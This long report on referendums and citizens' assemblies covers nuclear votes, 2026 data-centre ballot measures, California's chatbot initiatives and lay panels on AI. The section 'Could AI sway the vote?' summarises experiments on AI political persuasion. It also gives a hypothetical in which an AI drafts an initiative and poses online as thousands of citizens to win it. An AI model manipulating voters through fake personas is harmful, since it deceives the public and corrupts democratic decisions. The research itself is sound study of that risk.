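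Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. The political parties wrote three options, called lines, none of which would have kept nuclear power permanently.

| Option | What it proposed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Finish the planned reactors, up to 12, and phase them out as electricity needs allow | 18.9% |
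| Line 2 | The same, with more public ownership and energy saving | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Stop expansion and close the six running reactors within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank | | 3.3% |

Lines 1 and 2 described the phase-out in identical words. They were separate options largely because the Social Democrats did not want to share a ballot paper with the conservatives. Turnout was about 76%, but the result did not make clear exactly what the country had chosen. Line 2 came first with well under half of the vote. Lines 1 and 2 together had 58%, which one could read as support for twelve reactors or for eventually getting rid of them.

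Parliament set 2010 as the closing date, which was not on any of the ballot papers. In 2010, it voted by a margin of two votes to let companies replace old reactors, and six reactors are still running. The referendum was only advisory, so none of this broke the law. Offering more options lets people express more of what they think, but somebody then has to interpret the result, and in Sweden the parties that had written the options did this.

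### When staying at home counts

Italian voters can repeal existing laws by referendum but cannot write new ones, and the result counts only if at least half of the electorate votes. In November 1987 they voted on three provisions concerning nuclear power: the government's power to impose sites on unwilling communities, payments to communities that accepted plants, and the state utility's right to take part in reactors abroad. Turnout was 65%, and between 72% and 81% voted to repeal each provision. None of the repeals required a plant to close, but the government treated the results as a vote against nuclear power, and the last plants closed in 1990.

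A later Italian government prepared to build reactors again. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94% of voters voted to stop the plan, on a turnout of 55%. The 94% overstates how united Italians were, because supporters of new reactors could help their side more by staying home than by voting No. A No vote counted towards the 50% turnout needed for the result to be valid.

A referendum in Taiwan passes only if Yes votes outnumber No votes and come from at least a quarter of all eligible voters. On 23 August 2025, three months after the country's last reactor shut down, voters considered whether the Maanshan plant should operate again once the authorities had confirmed it was safe. About 4.34 million voted Yes and 1.51 million voted No. The Yes side won 74% of the vote, but the referendum failed because it needed about 5 million Yes votes. Within months, the state-owned power company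 was nevertheless preparing a restart plan.

The table shows what share of all eligible voters the larger side won in several of these votes.

| Vote | Turnout | Larger side | Share of all eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978 | 64% | 50.5% No | 32% |
| Switzerland 1990, moratorium | about 40% | 54.5% Yes | 22% |
| Switzerland 2004, stem cells | 37% | 66.4% Yes | 25% (just under) |
| Switzerland 2005, crops | 42% | 55.7% Yes | 24% |
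| Italy 2011 | 55% | 94% Yes | 52% |
| Taiwan 2025 | 30% | 74% Yes | 22% |

Under Taiwan's rule, both Swiss moratoriums and the stem cell law would have failed. A quorum prevents a small, keen minority from deciding for everyone, but it also in effect counts people who don't vote, because they are busy or happy with either result, as No votes. It therefore protects existing law. In a vote on superintelligence, a quorum would hinder development if voters were asked whether to allow companies to build it, but would hinder a ban if they were asked whether to impose one.

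Egger and Magni-Berton class Taiwan's 2025 vote as a plebiscite, a vote called from above, because the legislature and not the citizens put the question. They would not count it as direct democracy. They also class Kazakhstan's 2024 vote on its first nuclear power plant as a plebiscite. Officially, 71% of voters approved the plant, but the government that wanted it also controlled the campaign. A government that faces a free press and a real opposition has less control over the result, as Austria's government found. Lithuania's voters also rejected a planned plant in an advisory vote in 2012.

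### What voters knew

A survey after the 1979 Swiss vote found that about 15% of the No voters questioned thought they had voted against nuclear plants, when they had voted against the initiative to restrict them. Menzi calls the result an accidental No. If 15% of all No voters had switched, the initiative would have won about 56% of the vote, but it would still have needed three more cantons to pass. This estimate leaves out any Yes voters who made the opposite mistake.

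The same thing happened in 2005, when 13% of No voters had meant to reject gene technology. 68% of voters believed they were deciding on a general ban on genetically modified products. In 1990, according to Menzi's *Trotz der Katastrophe von Tschernobyl* (2010), more than a third expected the phase-out initiative to end nuclear power immediately, though its text read "as soon as possible".

These errors do not cancel out, which is a problem for anyone who relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If a proposal restricts a technology, a person who dislikes the technology may instinctively write "No", so the confusion mostly takes votes away from the restriction. A ballot that asked "Should companies be allowed to build new plants?" would avoid this.

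Voters understood the main choices better than the details. On the same day in 1990, 54.5% supported a pause in nuclear power and only 47.1% supported an exit, so at least 7% must have voted differently on the two. In 2016 voters rejected a fast exit that they thought unworkable, and they later accepted a slow one. Voters don't need to understand reactor physics to make these distinctions, provided that somebody trustworthy has explained what each choice would lead to.

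Voters who know little about a proposal can also take cues from groups whose interests they understand. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied a 1988 California ballot with five competing proposals on car insurance. Voters who knew little about the proposals but knew which one the insurance industry supported voted much as well-informed people did. Such shortcuts work when voters can easily tell what each group wants. They would be less reliable for AI, where some developers ask for regulation, others oppose it, and critics disagree about which of them to believe. Ireland has tried another remedy, asking citizens' assemblies to study a question before a referendum.

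### What money can do

In both 1979 and 1998, most of the campaign money opposed the initiatives. The electricity companies spent heavily against the 1979 initiative. Because the public owned those companies, some of the initiative's supporters were helping to pay for the campaign against it, but the government saw no harm to democracy in this. In 1998 the opponents of the gene initiative won what was then the country's most expensive campaign.

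It is hard to tell how much difference campaign spending made. Companies spend most when they have most to lose, and voters may share their worries for other reasons, as many did in 1998 because they hoped for cures. Most of these votes also lack complete spending figures, because Swiss campaigns did not have to disclose their finances until the 2020s. The 2005 result shows that government and business can lose together, although business had little at stake in that vote.

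Research on American state ballots suggests that money matters most when it is spent against a proposal. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found in the 1990s that business groups were much better at blocking proposals than at passing their own. To block a proposal, a group only has to make voters doubt it. If the same holds for AI, companies would find it easier to defeat a ban than to win a vote authorising superintelligence, so a rule that required voters' approval before building it would make companies win the harder kind of vote. AI-written campaign material could make it cheaper for everyone to raise doubts.

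### From reactors to AI

The Swiss gene votes are the closest precedent for AI, because gene technology also has many uses. In 1998 voters rejected a broad ban that threatened medicine, but they later accepted a narrow one on crops. A proposal to ban AI in general would probably fail too, since almost everyone could name a use they wanted to keep. Voters could more easily limit one use, such as AI in policing, or one kind of system, such as AI that improves itself. But a single general-purpose model may do medical research, assist the police and help develop its own successor. A ban on training that model would stop all of these uses at once, whereas a country can ban modified maize and still use modified bacteria to make insulin.

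Local consent may also apply to AI. Data centres, like reactors, affect people who live nearby, and several American communities voted on them in 2026. The 1979 initiative followed a sensible principle, that everyone within range of an accident should be asked for consent. For a superintelligence, that would mean asking everyone in the world, because an accident could affect them all.

Austria's No vote kept the Zwentendorf nuclear plant shut, but fallout from Chernobyl still reached the country. The ban did remove the risk from Austria's own reactors, which was most of the risk that a Yes vote would have added. A country that refused to build superintelligence would remove hardly any of the risk if another country built it. It would also have difficulty keeping out foreign AI systems, which people can use over the internet. A national vote could still matter in the few countries where frontier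 developers work, but the United States has never held a national referendum and its constitution does not provide for one, and China's citizens cannot force one.

Popular initiatives are also slow. The 1998 initiative took more than four and a half years to get from submission to a vote, and the 2016 one took four. That was tolerable for reactors, which take a decade or more to plan and build. But in September 2026, Amodei warned about what swarms of AI agents might do within 6 to 12 months. An initiative launched in response would still be collecting signatures when that period ended.

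The optional referendum is a better model. The Swiss will vote on a new law about eight months after it was passed, and the law cannot take effect before then. If a government had to license each large step in AI capability, and citizens could challenge a licence in this way, the delay would favour the public, because the developer would have to wait for the vote.

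## Popular votes on AI and its data centres

American voters have had almost no chance to decide how AI models may behave, but by early December 2026 they had decided 49 ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Supporters of limits won 46 of them. Attempts to put rules for chatbots to a vote in California made much less progress.

### Forty-one votes in one day

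The series began in April in Port Washington, a Wisconsin city that already had a large data-centre project backed by President Trump. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 that the city must ask them before creating a tax incremental district, where rising property taxes help pay for development, worth more than about $10 million. The rule restricts only future projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted 86% to 14% to ban data centres altogether. The ban stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*.

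On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures. Bonatesta (2026) sorted them by type in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

| Measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | | |
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
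| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Voters must approve certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Ohio |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| **Rejected** | | |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning land for industry | 4 | Ohio |
| Allowing data centres in a particular area | 1 | Nevada |
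| Terms for negotiating with a data-centre company | 1 | Ohio |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | North Dakota |

In every row but the last, voters chose the more restrictive side, approving 27 restrictions and rejecting 13 measures that favoured data centres. Nine of these 40 results were non-binding, and several others only set conditions. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results when it says that voters everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

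Ohio alone held 21 of the 41 votes, and four of those concerned parcels of land in one town, Wilmington, so the votes were not all independent or spread evenly across the country. Such votes also tend to happen where a company wants to build or where opponents have organised, and Mahoney reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. The results are therefore a poor estimate of what Americans in general think, but much better evidence that people usually vote against a nearby data centre when they get a vote on it.

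### Grove City's trigger, and two towns that went the other way

Under Issue 28 in Grove City, Ohio, voters must approve any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A data centre that exceeds only one of these limits still needs a vote. Running continuously, 20 megawatts would supply roughly 16,000 American homes, and the largest AI sites use many times that.

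This resembles a licence that citizens can refuse, which a public veto over frontier AI would need. But the limits on acres, megawatts and gallons mostly reflect the burden on neighbours, so a small data centre could run a dangerous model without exceeding any of them. A warehouse containing no AI could also exceed the land limit.

The Harwood vote doesn't necessarily show that residents support data centres. They voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved large projects. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, explains that the rule would not have affected the multibillion-dollar facility that Applied Digital already had under way there. It would also have covered other kinds of business, and the mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that a city of Harwood's size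 couldn't afford it. Someone who disliked data centres could still have voted No because of the cost.

Clarksville, Arkansas, came closer to endorsing a project. On 1 December its voters allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). One ballot question covered $50 billion for equipment and improvements, and the other covered $5 billion for land. The city council had approved both in July, and opponents then collected 425 signatures against each. With bonds like these, the company usually repays the lenders and makes agreed payments to the city in place of taxes. Neither question asked directly whether the data centre should exist, as McCauley (2026) points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. By December, many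 voters may have thought it was coming anyway and preferred to have the payments.

Two towns have yet to vote. Hollis, Maine, will decide on 8 December whether to pause new or expanded data centres for 180 days. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on banning data centres that use 25 megawatts or more. Mandan's proposal counts the combined demand of several data centres, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the ban by splitting one campus into smaller ones.

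Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several other petitions that had stalled by April without reaching the voters. A judge ruled that the charter of Independence, Missouri, did not allow a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Residents of Mason, Michigan, had the right to force a referendum and petitioned against the council's data-centre ordinance, but the council avoided a vote by repealing it. The mayor explained that the council could pass the ordinance again at its next meeting, whereas waiting for a vote would have suspended it for five months.

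### Jobs, bills and a say in the matter

Supporters of data centres say they bring jobs, growth and a larger tax base (Scott, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, 2026). Some local officials agree. Port Washington's mayor, Ted Neitzke, worries less about the data centre than about what would happen to the city's roads and high school without development. The city manager of Coweta, Oklahoma, predicts that the school district will gain most (Michigan Public, *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that*, 2026). How much a town gains depends on what it gives away to attract the project. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the sales tax exemption for them has reached about $1.9 billion, and the state Senate has proposed ending it.

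Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so the evidence for them comes mostly from campaigners and reporters. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Opponents also complain of air pollution and depleted water supplies, and Mahoney reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. Others resent how the decisions are made. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for the Harwood measure, said the speed of the existing project had "blindsided" residents.

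None of these motives has much to do with superintelligence. Some voters probably had wider fears about AI too, since polls show that most Americans want slower development. But a vote on a data centre doesn't reliably show what the voter thinks of AI, because someone who loves chatbots might oppose a noisy building next door, while someone who wants to ban superintelligence might support it because the school needs money.

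### What a siting vote controls

In a siting vote, residents can decide whether a data centre is built on a particular piece of land, how large it may be, how much power and water it may use, and sometimes what tax breaks it gets. They can't decide which model the company trains there, what the model may do or who may use it. Residents of Monterey Park, for example, can still use the same chatbots as before the ban. Only people who live nearby get a vote, as in the Swiss proposal of 1979 on reactors, though a misused or misaligned model could do damage anywhere.

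A local ban may not keep electricity bills down, which is what its supporters most want. Suppose a data centre adds $10 million a year to the costs of an electricity company with a million customers, which the company spreads equally among them. A town with 10,000 of those customers pays $100,000 a year wherever in the company's area the data centre stands. If the town refuses it and the next county accepts, the town pays the same and gets none of the taxes. It does avoid the noise, the traffic and any demand on its own water. To keep bills down, voters would do better to make data centres pay for the power lines and plants they need, and state regulators mostly decide that.

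It is unclear how many refused projects have moved elsewhere. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a company can usually look for another site, and it may choose one where residents have less money and time to fight. That would be a poor result for campaigners who want to protect communities that are already the most polluted.

State governments can restrict data centres over a wider area, but they may decline to. Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres, and according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, opponents then turned to local ballot measures. If enough places rejected data centres, frontier developers would have to pay more for sites or wait longer, and the votes would begin to affect the pace of AI. Computing power is also one of the few points at which governments could enforce limits on AI itself. But a town council has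 no inspectors to check what runs on the machines, and most of the 2026 measures did not try to regulate that.

### California's rival initiatives

California came closer to a vote on how AI should behave. Its citizens can propose ordinary laws as well as constitutional amendments, and in 2026 a proposed law needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the ballot. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that Californians have submitted 2,152 initiatives since 1911. Of these, 401 reached the ballot and 35% of those passed, so about one proposal in fifteen became law.

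Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, turned to a ballot initiative after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's chatbots in October 2025. The group had co-sponsored the bill, and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it. The group's chief executive, Jim Steyer, filed the initiative on 22 October. It was stricter than the bill and would have banned some chatbots for minors, required safety audits and, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, let children sue over harm.

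On 5 December, OpenAI had a rival initiative filed. CalMatters (2026) found that it largely repeated existing law. Under both texts, if voters approved both initiatives, only the one with more Yes votes would take effect.

That rule can enact the proposal that most voters like less. Suppose 50% vote Yes on both, 3% only on the strict proposal and 8% only on the mild one. The strict proposal gets 53% and the mild one 58%, so both pass and the mild one becomes law. This happens even if everyone who voted for both preferred the strict one, because voters can't rank the two on the ballot. A company that fears a popular proposal therefore has a good reason to put a weaker one beside it, whether or not that was OpenAI's plan.

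Voters never faced this choice, because the two sides merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. The new Parents & Kids Safe AI Act would have required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and stop targeting advertisements at children. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text and called it the most comprehensive effort on youth AI safety in the country. But the attorney general, rather than harmed families, would have enforced it. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that Steyer would still have preferred a bill.

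Other child-safety and privacy groups wanted OpenAI to withdraw. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a letter that called the protections too narrow and objected to the measure's limits on families' ability to sue. The letter said that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules", and noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. A critic quoted by LAist worried that the rules would be hard to update as quickly as chatbots change, because the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to amend the measure once voters had approved it.

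Neither proposal reached the ballot. In *Initiative*, an official notice, Hackeling (2026) told county registrars on 7 July that Common Sense's original proposal had too few signatures. On 21 August, Hackeling announced that the merged proposal also had too few.

The legislature acted instead. On 10 September Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies that fail to act may be liable. OpenAI supported the law and had helped to shape it. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic had also helped to shape it, and Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does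 not allow users under 18 (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*).

The threat of a popular vote may have helped produce this law, much as Swiss initiatives have prompted counter-proposals from parliament. California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative that has gathered enough signatures if legislators offer a compromise. But lawmakers had passed a similar bill in 2025 before anyone filed an initiative, and Raine's death had increased the pressure on them, so the initiatives may have mattered little.

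Another initiative, which Alexander Oldham filed in December 2025, would have created a state AI Safety Commission whose seven appointed members would regulate the companies that build advanced AI systems. Voters would have decided only whether to hand later decisions to these experts. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, the state recorded the initiative's withdrawal on 26 February, three weeks after clearing it to collect signatures.

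### Could AI sway the vote?

The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, thinks AI will make popular initiatives much more common and much less trustworthy. Writing a law used to require lawyers, collecting signatures required an organisation, and winning required a campaign that could reach millions of people. AI can help with all three. He imagines a European country in 2029 where an anti-immigration initiative passes with 58% of the vote after an AI model drafted it, directed the volunteers who collected signatures, and posed online as thousands of concerned mothers and retired soldiers to argue for it.

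Some AI help with petitions would be welcome. A chatbot might have told the petitioners in Marana that they had left out the legal descriptions of the land. Collecting signatures still seems to be hard, since even an initiative backed by OpenAI did not collect enough in California, though its sponsors may have stopped trying once a bill looked likely.

Experiments give a better idea of how well AI persuades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 language models and covering 707 political issues. People discussed an issue with a model that was trying to change their mind, then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the average rating moved by about 16 points compared with a control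 group, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start.

Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, which counts against David Altman's belief that messages fitted to each voter's values will be vastly more effective than anything broadcast to everyone. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

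In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. The test closest to a referendum on AI concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and there too they found large effects on support.

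These effects exceed those usually found for television advertisements. But in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in two experiments with 10,417 people that chatbots persuaded about as well as real campaign advertisements. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary methods, but thought the ordinary methods much easier to use on a large scale.

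A campaign would have difficulty getting voters to talk to its chatbot, because it can't count on being able to pay them as experimenters do. If the chatbot talks with 5% of voters and switches one in ten of them from No to Yes, the Yes vote rises by half a percentage point. That might just have reversed Austria's vote on the Zwentendorf reactor, but it wouldn't have changed the results in Port Washington, Monterey Park or Harwood, where the winning side got at least 66% of the vote.

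A frontier developer would have less trouble finding an audience, because people already go to its chatbot with questions. In a vote on whether to allow superintelligence, some of them would ask the chatbot how to vote, and the developer would have a large stake in its answer. Companies have also released much more capable models since these experiments, so the effects may now be larger than those measured.

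David Altman recommends labels on AI-generated political material, heavy penalties for faking a popular movement, and a compulsory delay between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote, to give people time to debate it. But if voters were considering a ban on some kind of AI, developers could use the delay to build it, unless the law made them stop until the vote.

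## Citizens' assemblies on technology and AI

Members of a citizens' assembly can study one question for days or months, while a voter who gives a ballot question ten minutes will probably rely on a slogan, a neighbour or a chatbot. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* gives the OECD's count of 733 such processes up to October 2023. Smaller ones are often called juries or panels. Few have dealt with AI, but the idea of asking lay people to judge a new technology is old. A board of residents ruled on gene research in Massachusetts two years before the Swiss first voted on nuclear power.

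### How an assembly works

1. **Mandate.** A sponsor, usually a government, sets the question and says what it will do with the answer.
2. **Lottery.** Organisers invite people at random, then draw the members from those who accept, weighting the draw so that the group resembles the population.
3. **Evidence.** Members hear specialists and interested parties and question them.
4. **Discussion.** They talk in small groups, where facilitators keep the loudest from taking over.
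5. **Vote.** They draft recommendations and vote on them.
6. **Response.** The sponsor says publicly which recommendations it accepts, and why it rejects the rest.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one assembly in detail. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and worked without using AI. On the first day, a professor explained how AI works and two members of parliament discussed regulation. On the second day, the residents heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day, they cut these to five and set objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals, voted where they disagreed, and watched the wording change on a large screen.

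The first and last steps were weak. No public authority had asked for the assembly, so none had promised to respond to it. The Center describes the 20 proposals only as a working basis for later debate. DemocracyNext cites a 2021 survey in France, Britain, Germany and Italy in which 55% to 71% thought governments should have to carry out an assembly's recommendations, but few governments have accepted such an obligation.

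EPFL also had a stake in the outcome. It helped pay for the assembly and supplied the lead expert, and the members then asked for lasting public funding of AI research, naming EPFL as an example. They may well have wanted this anyway, since in a survey before the assembly 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. They also viewed AI more favourably after the assembly, but there was no second group that heard different experts, so it is impossible to tell how much of that change came from the choice of speakers.

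### Who ends up in the room

A purely random panel can easily miss a small group. If the group makes up a share *s* of the population, a panel of *n* people contains none of its members with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 5% of the population and a panel of 12, that is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

| Panel size | Chance of missing a 5% group | Chance of missing a 1% group |
|---|---|---|
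| 12 | 54% | 89% |
| 24 | 29% | 79% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 150 | 0.05% | 22% |

Organisers can remove this risk by reserving seats, so that a 5% group always gets two places out of 40. But they can reserve seats only for traits they have thought to ask about, and each extra trait makes the others harder to balance. Two people also can't show how opinion divides within their group.

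Chance also affects the vote. Suppose 45% of the population supports a proposal. Before hearing any evidence, a random panel of 40 will have a majority in favour about one time in five, and a panel of 150 about one time in ten. A narrow vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of what the whole country would conclude.

Refusals skew an assembly's membership more than chance does. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 said they could attend all four days, so the final lottery drew on 2.5% of those invited. Among these volunteers, 49% had a degree, compared with 44% of all respondents, and 7% placed themselves well to the right in politics, compared with 11%. The weighted draw over-corrected the difference in education, lowering the share with degrees to 37.5%, and only slightly reduced the political difference.

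Weighting can correct only for characteristics that were measured. The Center suspects that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. An assembly on superintelligence would put off many of the same people, who may have the most reason to distrust a decision made by enthusiasts.

### Lay panels on gene technology

In 1976 Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. After two crowded hearings, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

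The council also asked the city manager to set up a review board. In a letter to the councillors, held in the records of the City of Cambridge (1976), he said he had decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. He looked for ordinary residents instead, so the members were laypeople but were not chosen by lottery. According to Cambridge Day, seven residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, met twice a week for four months. None had done biological research. They heard both sides, as a jury would, and agreed that the research should go ahead under safety rules adapted from national guidelines.

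The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had fought for a ban, but the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that he voted for the ordinance, which incorporated the board's eight recommendations and passed unanimously. The ordinance (Cambridge City Council, 1977) required laboratories, among other things, to write a manual of their procedures.

The board had advantages that an assembly on AI would lack. The moratorium stopped the riskiest work while the members deliberated, so the scientists had good reason to cooperate and help the board finish quickly. The council could also make rules for any laboratory in the city, and Harvard was not going to move, whereas a frontier AI developer that disliked a town's conditions could train its next model somewhere else.

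Denmark made lay panels routine through the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created to assess new technologies. From 1987 the board ran "consensus conferences" of about 14 people, who prepared over two weekends, chose the questions, put them to experts in public and wrote a joint statement. The first conference dealt with gene technology in industry and farming, and parliament afterwards kept genetically modified animals out of a state research programme. Tech Policy Press credits the board with building citizen deliberation into national technology policy, but parliament ended the board's public funding in 2011.

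Letting the members choose the questions gave them more control than most later panels have had. The panel's small size was a drawback, since a random group of 14 has a 49% chance of including no one from a minority that makes up 5% of the population. Requiring consensus may also hide disagreements that politicians ought to know about.

### Ireland's referendums and France's filter

Ireland has most often turned an assembly's advice into law by putting it to a popular vote. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 citizens drawn by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. It backed same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters agreed in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended that parliament allow abortion, and 64% of its members favoured allowing it for any reason in early pregnancy. In 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

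Irish voters have also rejected proposals that came from such bodies. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, they voted almost three to one against another of the Convention's ideas, a lower minimum age for presidents. In 2024 they heavily defeated two amendments on family and care that had grown out of an assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the assembly's wording. So an assembly's support doesn't guarantee that a proposal will pass, but it does mean that people like the voters themselves have examined it.

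French President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice", according to CESE, the official council that hosted the citizens' convention. They worked for more than eight months and delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Natura Sciences, a French environmental magazine, reports that Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146 "without filter".

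He did not keep that promise as most members understood it. The news site Reporterre calculated in March 2021, before parliament had passed the main climate law, that the government had taken up only about 10% of the proposals. The share is higher if weakened versions are included. For example, the members wanted to make "ecocide", or grave damage to nature, a serious crime, but the government created a lesser offence. The members rated that response 2.7 out of 10.

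The convention still influenced French policy. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, found that several of its recommendations were new to the political debate, and that the government responded better to the more detailed ones. But a government can quietly drop a few of 149 proposals much more easily than a single question that the whole country is waiting to vote on.

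### What panels on AI have recommended

| Panel | Members | Sponsor | Some of what members wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, February to April 2024 | 60 | Foreign ministry | Taxes on AI profits; stricter rules for deepfakes; human control of AI in defence |
| Ireland (health care only), September to December 2024 | 24 | IPPOSI, a platform of patient groups, scientists and industry | A regulator; AI that works alongside people |
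| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | EPFL and the University of Geneva | A federal AI office; a levy on providers whose AI destroys jobs; a label for human-made work |

The Belgian demands come from *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), which lists the panel's nine key messages, and the Irish ones come from The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). All three panels wanted people to stay in charge and governments to do more, and all three accepted that AI would spread. The Swiss members came closest to proposing a limit on capability, asking for restrictions on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. None of the panels recommended a ban on superintelligence, though they weren't asked about one.

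California instead invited every resident to comment on AI through its Engaged California programme, starting in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that participants most strongly supported making companies answer for harm, limiting AI's demands on people and the environment, and setting rules for safe use. Because this was an open consultation, the results show the views of residents who were motivated to take part.

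Ireland may hold the first national citizens' assembly on AI in general. A parliamentary committee asked for one in December 2025, as RTÉ reported, and again in June 2026. The second time, the committee's vice-chair, who belongs to a governing party, said the government "must" set it up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Who decides what a panel may discuss

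In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) accuse organisers of using panels to make existing policy look popular. They attended every session of the Belgian panel and of a 2023 European Commission panel on "virtual worlds", the shared digital spaces that companies such as Meta were then promoting.

The Commission asked 150 citizens what "should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", but not whether Europe should develop them at all. The organisers showed a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without identifying it as promotional. On the final weekend, a member still had to ask what the metaverse was. Of the 23 recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties.

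In Belgium, the organisers thought panel members had become too critical of AI, so they changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the picture. Petit and Oleart found no trade unions or digital rights groups among the more than 40 experts who took part. The timing was also poor, because the panel first met two months after the EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

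This is good evidence that the organisers tried to steer the assembly, but weaker evidence that they succeeded. Petit and Oleart write that calls for private investment and low taxes dominated the economic part of the Belgian results. But the nine messages also include taxing AI profits, exploring a universal income and treating deepfakes as "high risk", which the AI Act does not do. Technology companies are unlikely to have written that list. The complaint about the questions is harder to answer, because members can't recommend something that the mandate rules out. An assembly on advanced AI would need to be able to recommend against building it, and its members should be able to call their own witnesses.

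### The few and the many

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, objects to assemblies even when the organisers are fair, because people outside would have to defer blindly to a small group they did not choose. She writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Voters also cannot remove an assembly's members at the next election, as they can a member of parliament. According to Democracy Technologies, worries about taking power from elected representatives helped persuade Britain's Labour Party to drop a plan for assemblies. The organisers of the Belgian panel replied that it was only advisory.

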